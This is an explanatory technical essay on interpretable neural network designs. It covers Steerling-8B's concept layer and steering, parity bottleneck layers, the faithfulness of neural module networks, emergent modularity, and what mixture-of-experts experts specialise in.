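Suppose the text is "The tenant asked about the" and the candidates for the next word are *deposit* and *account*. To keep the arithmetic short, let the vectors have two numbers instead of 4,096, with $h$ = (2, 1), $W$ = (2, 1) for *deposit* and $W$ = (0, 3) for *account*. (All the numbers are invented.)

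| Part | Activation × vector | Adds to *deposit* | Adds to *account* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenancy law (known) | 0.8 × (2, 0) = (1.6, 0) | 3.2 | 0 |
| Banking (known) | 0.5 × (0, 1) = (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| An unknown concept | 0.3 × (1, 1) = (0.3, 0.3) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Residual | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Total | (2, 1) | 5.0 | 3.0 |

If these were the only two candidates, *deposit* would have a probability of 88%. A person can see that *tenancy law* contributed most of the score for *deposit* and can calculate the effect of removing it. Without that row, and with the others unchanged, the scores are 1.8 and 3.0, and the probability of *deposit* falls to 23%. In the finished model, at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts contribute at each position, so a reader has up to 32 names to look at for every word piece.

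### Why the sum is always the original vector

The last row of the table is no accident. The residual is whatever the concepts miss, so adding it back gives

$$\hat{k} + \hat{u} + (h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}) = h$$

for every possible input. Madsen and colleagues state this identity in an appendix. It means that the output layer receives exactly what it would receive if the concept layer were not there. An engineer could delete the layer from the finished model, connect $h$ straight to the output, and get the same text.

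The split would also be exact if the concept vectors were meaningless. Replacing the vector for *tenancy law* with an arbitrary one, (−1, 3), changes its contribution to (−0.8, 2.4) and the residual to (2.5, −2.2), but the totals are still 5.0 and 3.0. Madsen and colleagues correctly emphasise that their attribution involves no approximation, but exactness alone is not evidence that a concept's name is accurate.

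Editing requires care for the same reason. If someone sets *tenancy law* to zero and the program then recalculates the residual, the residual grows to (1.7, 0.2) and cancels the edit. The edit works only if the residual keeps its old value, in which case it is the same as subtracting (1.6, 0) from $h$. An engineer can subtract a vector from the last hidden state of any transformer. Because the equation itself doesn't constrain the model, anything that makes Steerling easier to inspect than an ordinary model must come from how training shaped $h$, the activations and the concept vectors.

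### What training rewards

Besides the usual loss for predicting missing words, Steerling's training has several terms and tricks meant to make the split informative. The concept loss ties the known activations to their labels. A label applies to a whole chunk and does not show which words express the concept, so the model computes the probability that the concept occurs at least once:

$$k_c^{\text{chunk}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_{c,t})$$

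where $k_{c,t}$ is the activation of concept $c$ at position $t$, and $t$ runs over the blanked-out positions in the chunk. With activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three positions, the result is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 78%. The loss is low when this probability is high for chunks that have the label and low for chunks that don't. But 75 positions with an activation of only 0.04 each also give 95%, so the loss does not require the concept to light up at the right word.

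The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to match $h - \hat{k}^{*}$, where $\hat{k}^{*}$ is what the known part would be if every activation equalled its label. The unknown concepts are thus meant to take up everything the labels leave over. Madsen and colleagues write that the residual is zero when the unknown part hits its target exactly, but this holds only if the known activations are right as well. Otherwise

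$$\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - (h - \hat{k}^{*}) = \hat{k}^{*} - \hat{k}$$

which is the error in the known concepts. If the model overlooks *tenancy law*, the residual supplies the missing vector, and the output layer gets the information although the list of concepts does not show it.

Two further measures apply to the unnamed parts. An independence loss penalises the covariance between the known and unknown parts to stop them from encoding the same thing, though it catches only linear relationships. Dropout sets randomly chosen parts of the residual to zero, at a rate of 10% in the main training and 30% later, so that the output layer cannot depend on the residual always being present.

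The remaining technique is to substitute true concepts for predicted ones during training to limit leakage. Training always replaces the known part with $\hat{k}^{*}$ at the start, does so half the time by the midpoint of the main run, and stops by the end of mid-training, a shorter second stage on different data.

Madsen and colleagues tested the effect of the substitution on a smaller model, with about 1.5 billion parameters. They listed the word pieces that each concept's vector promotes most and had Mistral Small rate, from 1 to 5, how well these matched the concept's name. The average rating reached about 3.7 when the substitution continued half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when it faded out completely during the main training. The model predicted text equally well in both cases.

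### How much passes through the named concepts

Madsen and colleagues measure the concept layer's share of a prediction as

$$\frac{|a| + |b|}{|a| + |b| + |r|}$$

where $a$, $b$ and $r$ are the amounts that the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual add to a word piece's score. They average this share over many predictions.

| Stage of training | Known and unknown concepts together | Residual |
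|---|---|---|
| After the main run | 85.1% | 14.9% |
| After mid-training | 87.6% | 12.4% |
| After instruction tuning | 89.3% | 10.7% |

*Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs' release announcement, likewise gives a single figure of over 84% for known and unknown concepts combined. For inspection, the known concepts' share matters most, and readers can't work it out from a combined figure. In the worked example, the measure gives 92% for *deposit*, and known concepts account for 74 of those points. If *tenancy law* had been an unknown concept, the measure would still be 92%, but only 10 points would come from named concepts.

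The unknown share may be large, because there are three times as many unknown concepts as known ones, four times as many can be active at once, and they are trained to account for everything that the labels miss. The measure can also overstate the concepts' contribution when the known and unknown parts cancel out. If the known part adds 10 to a score, the unknown part subtracts 10 and the residual adds 2, the concepts get 91% of the credit for a score that equals the residual.

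The unknown concepts need interpreting after training, as a sparse autoencoder's features do. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50. It also argues that tools applied after training cannot fully solve the problem of interpretation, because a model's activations can be split up in infinitely many ways and nothing marks one way as correct. This is a good argument for fixing the vocabulary before training, as Guide Labs did with the known concepts, but it also counts against the unknown concepts, because no label fixes what they mean.

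The layer does not escape superposition either, although Madsen and colleagues say it does. Each concept has its own vector, but 134,928 vectors in a space of 4,096 dimensions have to overlap. To save memory, the researchers also built all the vectors for unknown concepts from 256 shared directions. Turning up one unknown concept therefore moves the hidden state along directions that many others use.

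Guide Labs removed the residual from the finished model to test how much the model relies on it, and this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. But training the 1.5-billion-parameter model without a residual lowered its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. Madsen and colleagues decided that this drop was too large and kept the residual.

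Their decision moves away from the company's earlier design. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described a concept layer that passed on only $\hat{k} + \hat{u}$, a real bottleneck, and reported accuracy almost equal to ordinary models'. The 256 shared directions may explain part of the difference, since they prevent the unknown concepts from reproducing most of what the known ones do not capture. With a full set of directions, the concepts' share in the smaller model was about 90% instead of 80%.

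### Does the layer explain the model, or only its last step?

The concept layer receives $h$ only after all 32 transformer layers have finished. If the model completes "The capital of the country where Mozart was born is" with *Vienna*, the layer might list *Austrian geography* and *classical composers*. It would not show whether the model first worked out the country and then its capital, or just associated Mozart with Vienna. The vocabulary makes this worse because nearly all the concepts are topics. A reader who sees "Tenancy law contributed 3.2" learns what the text is about, which they often know already, but learns little about how the model reached its answer.

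Madsen and colleagues largely concede the point. They describe inherent interpretability as a guarantee for particular questions, "not a global claim about every neuron or attention head". Ismail and colleagues offer a partial remedy that traces a concept's activation back to words in the prompt. The method moves a word's vector in small steps from the vector for a blank to its real value and adds up how the activation responds. Steerling was trained on many blanks, so a blank represents a missing word better than it would in most models. The method can show that the word *tenant* increased the activation of *tenancy law*, but the 32 layers in between remain as obscure as in any other transformer.

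A forum post with the same title as the announcement, *Steerling-8B*, raises a different worry, which is that training activations to match labels, as Guide Labs does, could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts have no causal effect on its decisions. In general, a measure of what a model is thinking becomes less trustworthy once training rewards the model for scoring well on it.

The developers answer that the concepts are part of the computation because each one adds a term to every score. That would be convincing for the 2025 design, but with the residual in place, deleting the layer doesn't change a word of the output, so the terms show only one way of dividing up $h$. Removing the residual is a better test, and Steerling did well on it, but that test left the unknown concepts in place. A more informative test would remove individual known concepts and compare the effect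 with that of removing random vectors of the same size. Anyone can try this because the weights are public. Classmethod's *Can You See What's Inside?* describes running the model on a DGX Spark, a desktop computer.

Some of the evidence that the concepts match their names is also weaker than it looks. The finished model's concept loss, averaged over all known concepts, is 0.002. But the small labelling model gives a chunk only about eight labels out of 33,732, so a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8 in 33,732 would also have a loss of about 0.002. Guide Labs' other figure is more informative. In 96.2% of comparisons, Steerling gives a higher score where a concept is present than where it is absent. That is far better than chance, but with so many concepts, an error rate of 3.8% could still put over a thousand absent concepts ahead of one that is present.

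The best support comes from the words that the concept vectors promote. The match was rated 3.73 out of 5 on average after the main training run, which did not directly reward it. However, Mistral Small gave the ratings and had also written the tags and names.

### Steering by concept

If a concept has its own vector in the model, adding more of that vector should make the model write about the concept. Madsen and colleagues tested this with 72 randomly chosen concepts. They scaled each concept's vector to a standard strength and added it to the hidden states at the blank positions, in every transformer layer from a chosen one onward. Mistral Small rated the texts from 0 to 2 on how strongly they expressed the concept and, separately, on how well they read. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings, which is low if either is low.

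| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the main run, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| After the main run, concept described in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After the main run, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| After mid-training, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but the text read much worse. Putting the concept's name and description in the prompt gave the best combined score, higher even than that of the improved model in the last row. Before mid-training, about a third of the concepts did not respond to steering at any strength. Madsen and colleagues had expected a model with an explicit concept layer to be steerable, and they concluded that it had never learned to use an added vector.

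They therefore trained the model to respond to steering. During mid-training, they added concept vectors at words that express the concept and rewarded the model for activating that concept and for favouring words associated with it. Compared with training without this step, the concept score rose only from 1.208 to 1.244, but quality rose from 0.989 to 1.139, so the step mostly helped the model keep writing well while being steered. Its scores on general benchmarks hardly changed.

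An earlier test by the company had similar results. Nguyen (2026), in *Steering Interpretable Language Models*, steered Steerling towards 100 concepts, using 20 prompts for each. The concept score rose from 0.015 to 0.783, and quality fell from 1.633 to 1.371.

These results are useful, but they provide little evidence about whether the concept layer helps people inspect the model, because the added vectors enter the transformer long before that layer, as they do when researchers steer ordinary models. Steerling's contribution is a ready-made, named vector for each of 33,732 topics, so nobody has to search for one.

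Suppressing a concept turned out to need a workaround. The obvious method is to subtract the concept's contribution from every word's score. A concept's vector lowers some scores as well as raising others, though, so subtracting it promotes the words it had been holding down. Suppressing *academic and commercial publishing* in this way made the model favour *problem* and *breakpoints*. Madsen and colleagues now subtract only the positive contributions,

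$$\ell_v \to \ell_v - s \, \max(0,\; W_v \cdot e_c)$$

where $e_c$ is the concept's vector scaled to length one and $s$ is the strength, and they also push the hidden states away from the concept. The subtraction works like a filter on vocabulary. It makes publishing words less likely whether or not the concept was active and whatever the model's reason for using them.

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes using suppression for safety. An auditor would look up which concepts contributed to a harmful answer, such as instructions for making explosives, and then suppress them while the model runs. This would be much quicker than retraining. The method depends on the harmful content passing through concepts that the auditor can recognise, so the known concepts' share matters here too.

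### What the layer costs

The concept layer adds relatively few parameters to a large model. It makes up about 4% of Steerling's parameters, compared with 89% in a model whose transformer has only 10 million. To test whether the layer makes models worse, Madsen and colleagues trained ordinary and diffusion language models of many sizes, with and without it, and measured how the loss fell as computing increased. In ordinary models, ten times as much computing lowered the best achievable loss by about 13% without the layer and 15% with it. In diffusion models, it lowered the loss by about 11% without the layer and 15% with it.

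The faster improvement doesn't show that the layer helps. As the researchers point out, small models are overloaded by 33,732 concepts and start from a worse position, so they have more to gain from growing. The faster improvement also didn't last. A straight line extended to Steerling's budget predicted a loss of 2.25, but the actual loss was 2.72. A curve that levels off at a minimum loss came closer, predicting 2.61.

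The paper concludes that interpretability carries a small penalty that stays fixed as models scale up. That seems right within the range of the matched models. But the largest matched model with a concept layer used about 1/250 as much compute as Steerling, and Madsen and colleagues compare Steerling only with other developers' models, which differ from it in many ways besides the concept layer.

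Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of Llama 2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%), which used only slightly more computing. Llama 3 8B scored 60.0% and OLMo 2 7B scored 67.3%, both with at least twice as much computing as Steerling. LLaDA 8B, the most similar of these models because it also uses diffusion, scored 61.8%. All of these models are far below today's best. Some of Steerling's deficit was unrelated to concepts, because the researchers blanked out too many words late in the main training run and included little mathematics and code. Mid-training on better data raised its score on grade-school mathematics from 14.0% to 44.4%.

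### Parity bottlenecks: no names, but no way around

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers*, made nearly the opposite choices. They put a bottleneck before the feed-forward block in every layer, so it constrains computation throughout the model, not just at the end. Each block receives only a sum of a limited number of features, and no residual restores the information those features leave out. But the features have no names until someone interprets them.

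The design resembles the codebooks of Tamkin and colleagues but needs much less memory, because Mack and colleagues calculate each feature's vector from its number instead of storing a learned table of vectors for every layer. Each coordinate of the vector depends on its own fixed selection of the number's binary digits. The coordinate is positive if those digits contain an even number of ones and negative if they contain an odd number. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary, so a coordinate that depends on the first and last digits is positive, while one that depends only on the last digit is negative. If the selections are chosen well, millions of vectors can be almost at right angles to each other. Training cannot change these vectors, so the network has to learn to place useful information along them.

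This takes far more compute than Steerling's layer. A parity model with 1.3 billion parameters needed 20 billion tokens of text to reach roughly the loss that an ordinary model reached with 3 billion tokens. Each token also took longer to process, and Mack and colleagues estimate that training takes 8 to 14 times as much compute overall. Some information can also bypass the bottleneck, because attention still reads the ordinary hidden vectors. In addition, each active feature has a continuous strength, which can carry extra information as concept scores do.

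In return, the features gave better control than those of sparse autoencoders trained on ordinary models with a similar loss. The researchers used three tasks whose mechanisms earlier work had mapped, such as choosing *he* or *she* to match a name, and counted how many features they had to edit to change the answer. The parity model needed fewer edits in all three. Its advantage was smallest on the task that depends most on attention, which has no bottleneck in this design. Steering the parity model also produced a higher peak concept score, about 0.23 compared with 0.18 for the ordinary model, and fluency declined more slowly as the steering got stronger, possibly because later bottlenecks discard the parts of an added vector that match no strong feature.

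The parity features also did slightly better in a search for single features that detect a given property of a text. They did worse than the sparse autoencoders' features on a test of how well a language model can describe what a feature responds to, even though the ordinary model had never been forced to compute with the autoencoders' features.

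## Whether a module does the job it is named for

Engineers can name a network's modules as well as the messages inside it, such as phonemes, bird attributes and topics. A module called "find" is supposed to find things and one called "count" to count them. If they do, a person can follow the network's reasoning step by step. *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks* (Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues, 2015) introduced networks of this kind to answer questions about pictures.

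### From a question to a chain of modules

A standard grammar program analyses the question, and the result determines which modules the network uses and how they connect. The modules mostly pass each other attention maps, which are grids of numbers that are high where a module has located something in the picture. The network needs five modules to answer "Is there a red shape above a circle?"

| Module | Input | Intended output |
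|---|---|---|
| attend[red] | The picture | A map that is high on red shapes |
| attend[circle] | The picture | A map that is high on circles |
| re-attend[above] | The circle map | The same map, shifted upwards |
| combine[and] | The red map and the shifted map | A map that is high where both are |
| measure[is] | The combined map | "Yes" if anything is left |

The network uses the same attend[red] module for every question about red things, which makes the module more likely to learn one job. On artificial pictures of coloured shapes, the module network answered 90.6% of questions correctly, compared with 65.3% for an earlier network without modules and 63.0% for always giving the most common answer. When Andreas and colleagues left all questions that required six modules out of the training data, the network still answered 89.7% of them correctly.

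But training doesn't use the modules' names, which Andreas and colleagues call "a notational convenience". Before training, attend[cat] has no particular connection to cats, and all the modules learn together from the final answers.

For photographs, the system also has a separate recurrent network that reads the question and proposes its own answer without using the modules. The system averages this proposal with the modules' proposal. The modules alone got 42.7% of the answers right, and the combined system got 54.8%. If the combined system answers that a bear is brown, it may only have learned that bears are usually brown.

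### Comparing the steps with their names

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, checked the intermediate steps systematically. In their main task, the model receives two photographs and a sentence and decides whether the sentence is true. An object detector proposes 36 boxes in each photograph, and modules such as find and filter give each box a probability. For "All the dogs are black", the program is

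equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

which compares the number of dogs with the number of black dogs. The researchers supplied correct programs, so mistakes in analysing the grammar could not affect the results.

For 536 examples, annotators drew the boxes each module should select. A selected box counted as right if it overlapped enough with a drawn one. The faithfulness score, from 0 to 1, is high only if a module selects most of the right boxes and few wrong ones. The detector's boxes are imperfect, so the best possible score was 0.89.

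Trained only on the true-or-false answers, the most accurate module network judged 71.2% of sentences correctly, compared with 71.7% for the ordinary network it was built on. The module network's faithfulness score was 0.11. In one example, the count module gave the correct number, three, although the find module had given meaningless probabilities to most of the boxes.

Strict scoring partly explains the low score. When the researchers stopped penalising boxes that overlapped slightly with the right object, it rose to 0.25. The score also doesn't show whether a module is doing a different job or doing its own job badly, and either failure misleads a person who trusts the module's name. Find scored 0.71 on dogs but 0.05 on safety pins, perhaps because few of its training examples included them.

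### Why a correct answer leaves the steps open

Suppose one module computes $g(x)$ from the picture and the next applies $f$ to the result. For any reversible recoding $h$,

$$f(g(x)) = f\big(h^{-1}(h(g(x)))\big)$$

The first module could therefore output $h(g(x))$, a scrambled message, and the second could unscramble it. The answer would be the same, so training on answers alone does not favor the readable version. (The CTC loss prevents this scrambling in speech models by tying the message to the words of the transcript.) One module can also do another's job. If the task is to count black dogs, the find module can select only the black ones and the filter module can pass them all on.

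*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) calls such solutions reasoning shortcuts. It gives the example of a driving model whose red-light concept also responds to pedestrians. The car should stop for both, so its decisions are correct. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) describes a model that learns to read two handwritten digits from their sum alone. If the sum is 10, the digits could be 1 and 9, 2 and 8, or any of seven other ordered pairs. One labelled image of each digit is enough to resolve the ambiguity.

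More varied questions can also sometimes prevent a model from learning the wrong concepts. If the training data include two 4s with the sum 8, and the model reads both the same way, it must read each as 4 to get the sum right. In the driving example, more data of the same kind would not help, because as long as the only rule is to stop for either hazard, a model could swap the two concepts without changing any decision.

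### Weaker modules and extra labels

If the second module is too simple to unscramble a message, the first has to send one it can use directly. Subramanian and colleagues applied this idea to the `count` module. Their most flexible version receives visual features as well as the boxes' probabilities, so it can detect dogs without relying on `find`. The simplest version adds up the probabilities, which forces `find` to mark the right boxes, but this method counts twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each as one object. An intermediate version with fewer than 300 parameters learns to ignore improbable and overlapping boxes but receives no visual features.

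They also dealt with information leaking between words. In "red car", a transformer's vector for *car* may contain information about *red*, so find[car] can learn to find only red cars. To prevent this, they blanked out the words a module was not supposed to use. Separately, they pretrained find and filter on another dataset, in which people had marked the objects.

| Version | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
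|---|---|---|
| Flexible count | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Count that adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small count | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| Small count, other words blanked out | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| Small count, find and filter pretrained | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| Small count with both changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

The last version was 2.5 points less accurate but more than four times as faithful, and it needed no object labels for the task itself. Its faithfulness score was still only about half of the possible 0.89.

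Extra training labels made modules better at their named jobs on questions about written passages, without reducing accuracy. The modules select words, and Subramanian and colleagues measured how far the selections were from the correct ones, so lower is better. They used simple rules to pick out relevant numbers and dates, which gave them training labels for two modules without hand annotation. The measure fell from 11.2 to 6.5, and the score for correct answers rose slightly, from 65.3 to 65.7. The measure for the find module also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6, although that module received no extra labels.

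The choice of modules also affects faithfulness, measured here by a score where lower is better. Removing a module that extracts an answer directly from the passage, bypassing the other steps, improved faithfulness from 9.5 to 6.9 but lowered the answer score from 63.5 to 60.8. Removing the module that picks the largest number worsened faithfulness to 8.4. Without it, when a question asks about the longest touchdown, the `find` module has to choose the longest one itself.

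It is less clear whether faithful modules cope better with new kinds of questions. A text model trained with the extra labels on questions about maximums and "greater than" scored 78.3 on questions about minimums and "less than", compared with 32.3 without the labels. But on the photographs, the least faithful model tended to generalise best.

Another remedy is to train the modules separately. *A Neurosymbolic Agent System for Compositional Visual Reasoning* (2025) describes successors to neural module networks, such as VisProg and ViperGPT, that write Python programs which call existing vision models. An object detector trained on its own labels can still make mistakes, but it won't learn to do a different job as a result of training on the system's final answers. This approach still requires labels for each module, but other people have usually already collected them.

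### When the correct division is known

Nobody knows the ideal division of labour for photographs, so Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, generated data for which they did know it. In the simplest version, each example has two numbers and a rule $c$, and the answer is

$$y = \alpha_c x_1 + \beta_c x_2$$

with different coefficients for each rule. The network has as many modules as there are rules, so ideally each module learns one rule. Its output is a weighted average of the modules' answers.

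The researchers trained about 20,000 models of four kinds on 2 to 32 rules. The first kind was an undivided network. In the second, the modules' weights depended on the whole input, and in the third, they depended on the rule alone. In the fourth, the researchers assigned one module to each rule by hand.

One of their measures is collapse, which shows how neglected the least-used module is:

$$C = 1 - R \min_m p(m)$$

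where $R$ is the number of modules and $p(m)$ is module $m$'s average share of the weight. With four modules, if the least-used one has 5% of the weight, collapse is 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8. If all four have equal shares, it is 0. Other measures show how close the modules come to a one-to-one match with the rules.

The learned divisions matched the rules better than random ones did, but the match was far from one-to-one and got worse as the number of rules grew. This happened even when the weights depended only on the rule. The hand-assigned models usually performed best, especially with many rules. The ordinary modular models did only slightly better than the undivided ones.

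Reasoning shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, because here the correct division gave better answers. The modular networks could have represented this division, but training did not find it. Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each model, and they tested only networks that blend the modules' answers. Kirsch, Kunze and Barber (2018) had more success in *Modular Networks* with a method that tries several choices of module for each example and keeps the best. The method learned a perfect division, but on a problem with only two rules.

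### Reusable parts in ordinary networks

Modules might also form in networks that weren't designed to have them. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) looked for such modules by freezing a trained network and learning which weights it didn't need for one part of its task. The remaining weights are the module for that part.

One network had to compute two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, with separate inputs and outputs for each. A single adder would have been enough, but the network learned addition twice. After the researchers removed the weights needed for the first sum, it still got 94% of the second sums right, compared with 20% of the first. A recurrent network also learned addition twice, and got 100% of the second sums right and 2% of the first. When the researchers copied input and output weights so that the same hidden layers could serve both sums, their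 method correctly found almost complete sharing.

Different operations can share weights if they use the same inputs and outputs. In a network that either added or multiplied two numbers, removing the weights for multiplication lowered accuracy on addition to 20%. Even if an engineer correctly identifies the weights that do addition, removing them may damage other skills that use the same weights. The network may also still be able to add, because it may have a duplicate adder elsewhere.

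Some skills are easier to isolate. In a small image classifier, removing the weights needed only for one class lowered accuracy on that class by 40% to 60% and had little effect on the others. Without its airplane weights, the network misclassified airplanes as birds and ships, which also tend to have blue backgrounds.

Looking at individual neurons can miss modules. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) searched a recurrent network trained on 11 tasks for two parts such that removing either would impair one of two tasks and spare the other. Their score for this separation was 0.00 when each part had to be a set of neurons, but 0.47 when it could be a set of directions that combine many neurons. The researchers had to choose the two tasks in advance, so the method tests for a suspected module and does not list the network's modules.

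Training can also encourage a network to form separate parts without naming them. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-driven emergence of functional modularity in multitask neural networks*, penalised large weights in small networks that learned five arithmetic rules, which pushed many weights to zero. In the deepest hidden layer, a measure of how far the important weights specialised in single rules rose from 0.277 to 0.883. The researchers also reconnected the extracted parts to reproduce a composite calculation without retraining. This is more reuse than Csordás and colleagues found, and it required no labels for intermediate steps, but the main networks had only three hidden layers of 300 neurons.

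### Experts with assigned roles

In mixture-of-experts models, each expert's specialty usually emerges during training. Kim, Babiker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Role Specialization Matter for Explanation Faithfulness in Mixture-of-Experts?*, studied a design that assigns each expert a role. In one task, the model classifies app screens from a screenshot and a wireframe, a simplified drawing of the layout. One expert handles information found only in the screenshot, and another handles information found only in the wireframe. A "redundancy" expert handles information found in both, and a "synergy" expert handles information that emerges only when they are combined. During training, the program replaces one input with noise and penalises experts whose outputs don't fit their roles. For example, it penalises the screenshot expert if its output changes when the wireframe is replaced.

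These roles did not keep the experts' internal vectors distinct. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means equivalent, their average similarity was 0.48. Kim and colleagues lowered the average to 0.05 by adding a penalty for similarity.

They then tested explanations that rank input features by importance. If an explanation is faithful, removing the top-ranked features should lower the model's score for its chosen answer much more than removing random ones. The last column shows that difference.

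| Assigned roles | Similarity penalty | Classification score | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 52.1 | 16.5 |
| Yes | No | 52.7 | 13.2 |
| No | Yes | 52.1 | 17.5 |
| Yes | Yes | 52.1 | 29.1 |

Roles alone made the explanations slightly less faithful, but roles and the penalty together made them much more faithful, with almost no loss of accuracy. The size of the gain is uncertain, because the 29.1 is an average over three runs with a standard deviation of 11.4. The researchers also chose the penalty's strength partly by how much it improved faithfulness on validation data. Faithfulness also improved on medical records and film genres. But in a standard mixture of experts with no assigned roles, the penalty raised faithfulness from 20.2 to 29.0, so the roles may not be essential.

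These explanations concern input features, so they don't show whether the experts perform their roles. To test that, Kim and colleagues used artificial data in which they knew which expert should handle each example. Depending on the role, the correct expert received 16% to 31% of the routing weight without the penalty and 27% to 42% with it. The 27% was the synergy expert's share on examples that required synergy, barely above the 25% that each of the four experts would get from an equal split.

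## What the experts in a mixture-of-experts model specialise in

The experts in most large language models have no assigned roles, unlike those in Kim and colleagues' study, so any division of labour has to emerge during training. Developers use mixtures of experts mainly to save computation, because such a model can store many more parameters than it uses for any one token (a word piece or other symbol). If the experts came to specialise in tasks that people could recognise, models already in wide use would be modular without extra design work.

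### How the layer works

Each layer of an ordinary transformer has one feed-forward block, which processes every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with many smaller blocks, the experts, and a router. The router is usually a single matrix $P$ with one row per expert. Multiplying the hidden vector $h$ by $P$ gives each expert a score. The layer keeps the $k$ experts with the highest scores and turns those scores into weights $g_i$ with the softmax function. The output is

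$$y = \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } k} g_i \, E_i(h)$$

where $E_i(h)$ is the vector that expert $i$ computes. The model then adds $y$ to the residual stream.

Suppose $h$ is (2, 1), there are four experts and the layer keeps two. (The numbers are invented.)

| Expert | Row of the router | Score | Weight | Expert's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.73 | (1, 3) |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.27 | (2, 0) |
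| C | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0 | not computed |
| D | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 | not computed |

The layer adds 0.73 × (1, 3) + 0.27 × (2, 0), or about (1.27, 2.19), to the stream. Experts C and D require no computation for this token.

Left alone, training tends to favour a few experts and neglect the rest. Many developers therefore add a load-balancing loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{balance}} = \alpha N \sum_{e=1}^{N} f_e P_e$$

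where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_e$ the fraction of tokens sent to expert $e$, $P_e$ the average probability that the router gives it, and $\alpha$ a small constant such as 0.01. If four experts share the tokens equally and one expert handles each token, the loss is $\alpha$. If one expert gets everything, it is $4\alpha$. The loss thus pushes every expert towards an equal share of the text, whatever the text is about. With perfect balance, the shares in four open models would be as follows.

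| Model | Experts per layer | Active for each token | Share of tokens per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 8 | 2 | 25% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 12.5% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 6.25% |

### Modules without a vocabulary

A mixture-of-experts model is modular, but the interface between its experts isn't readable because they have no vocabulary of their own. They all read from and write to the same residual stream, and nothing in training ties a number in an expert's output to a word or a concept, whereas the CTC loss does this for speech encoders.

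The router's choices are discrete. An engineer can record which eight experts processed a token and count how often each combination occurs, as with the codes of a codebook. But a layer with 128 experts can choose eight of them in about 1.4 trillion ways, and the record shows only which experts ran, not the vectors they produced. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) mentions security research in which these records leaked information about users' queries. The choices are therefore informative, but a person can interpret them only if each expert has a job that can be described.

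### Less superposition in small models

Experiments with very small networks give one reason to expect experts to have clearly defined roles. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) trained models to compress and then reconstruct a list of 100 numbers, most of them zero, with each number representing one feature. An ordinary model had 20 hidden dimensions, and three mixture-of-experts models split the same total among 4, 10 or 20 experts.

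The ordinary model relied on superposition to store more features than it had dimensions. The mixtures stayed closer to one feature per dimension, and superposition decreased as the number of experts grew. This is because the router sends different inputs to different experts, and two features can interfere with each other only if they share an expert, so fewer features can interfere with any given one.

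The ordinary model reconstructed its input better than the mixtures did at every level of sparsity, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. The mixtures had less superposition partly because they stored fewer features.

Chaudhari and colleagues attribute the effect to the proportion of experts active at once. But in this comparison that proportion hardly changed (one in four, two in ten and five in twenty), while the number and size of the experts did. The proportion did vary in some even smaller models, with up to three experts and one active, and superposition generally fell there too.

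Of 1,000 experts from 100 models with ordinary random starting weights, 461 had no feature to themselves. The researchers note that their features were artificial and independent of each other, and that the results may not carry over to large transformers.

### Probing the neurons inside experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, looked for the same effect in 12 real language models, some with experts and some without. They chose 58 concepts, including parts of speech and elements of program code and LaTeX, a typesetting language. For each concept, they trained probes that could use between 1 and 64 neurons. If a probe with one neuron works nearly as well as one with 64, the concept has a neuron that responds to it cleanly.

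They measured success with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the probe finds most of the tokens with the concept and raises few false alarms. In the mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often came close to the best possible score. In ordinary models, single neurons did much worse, and scores improved only as the probe used more neurons. Mixtral, which has the largest proportion of active experts, benefited less than models with sparser routing. OLMoE also beat an ordinary model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token, so total size is unlikely to explain the result.

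The design favours the mixtures in other ways, however. The researchers trained a probe on every layer of an ordinary model and on every expert in every layer of a mixture, then reported the best probe for each concept. An ordinary model with 16 layers gets 16 attempts, while OLMoE gets 1,024. The best of 1,024 attempts will usually look better than the best of 16, even if the typical expert has no advantage. The results therefore show that at least one expert has a clean neuron for *closing bracket*, but they provide little evidence about the neurons of an average expert.

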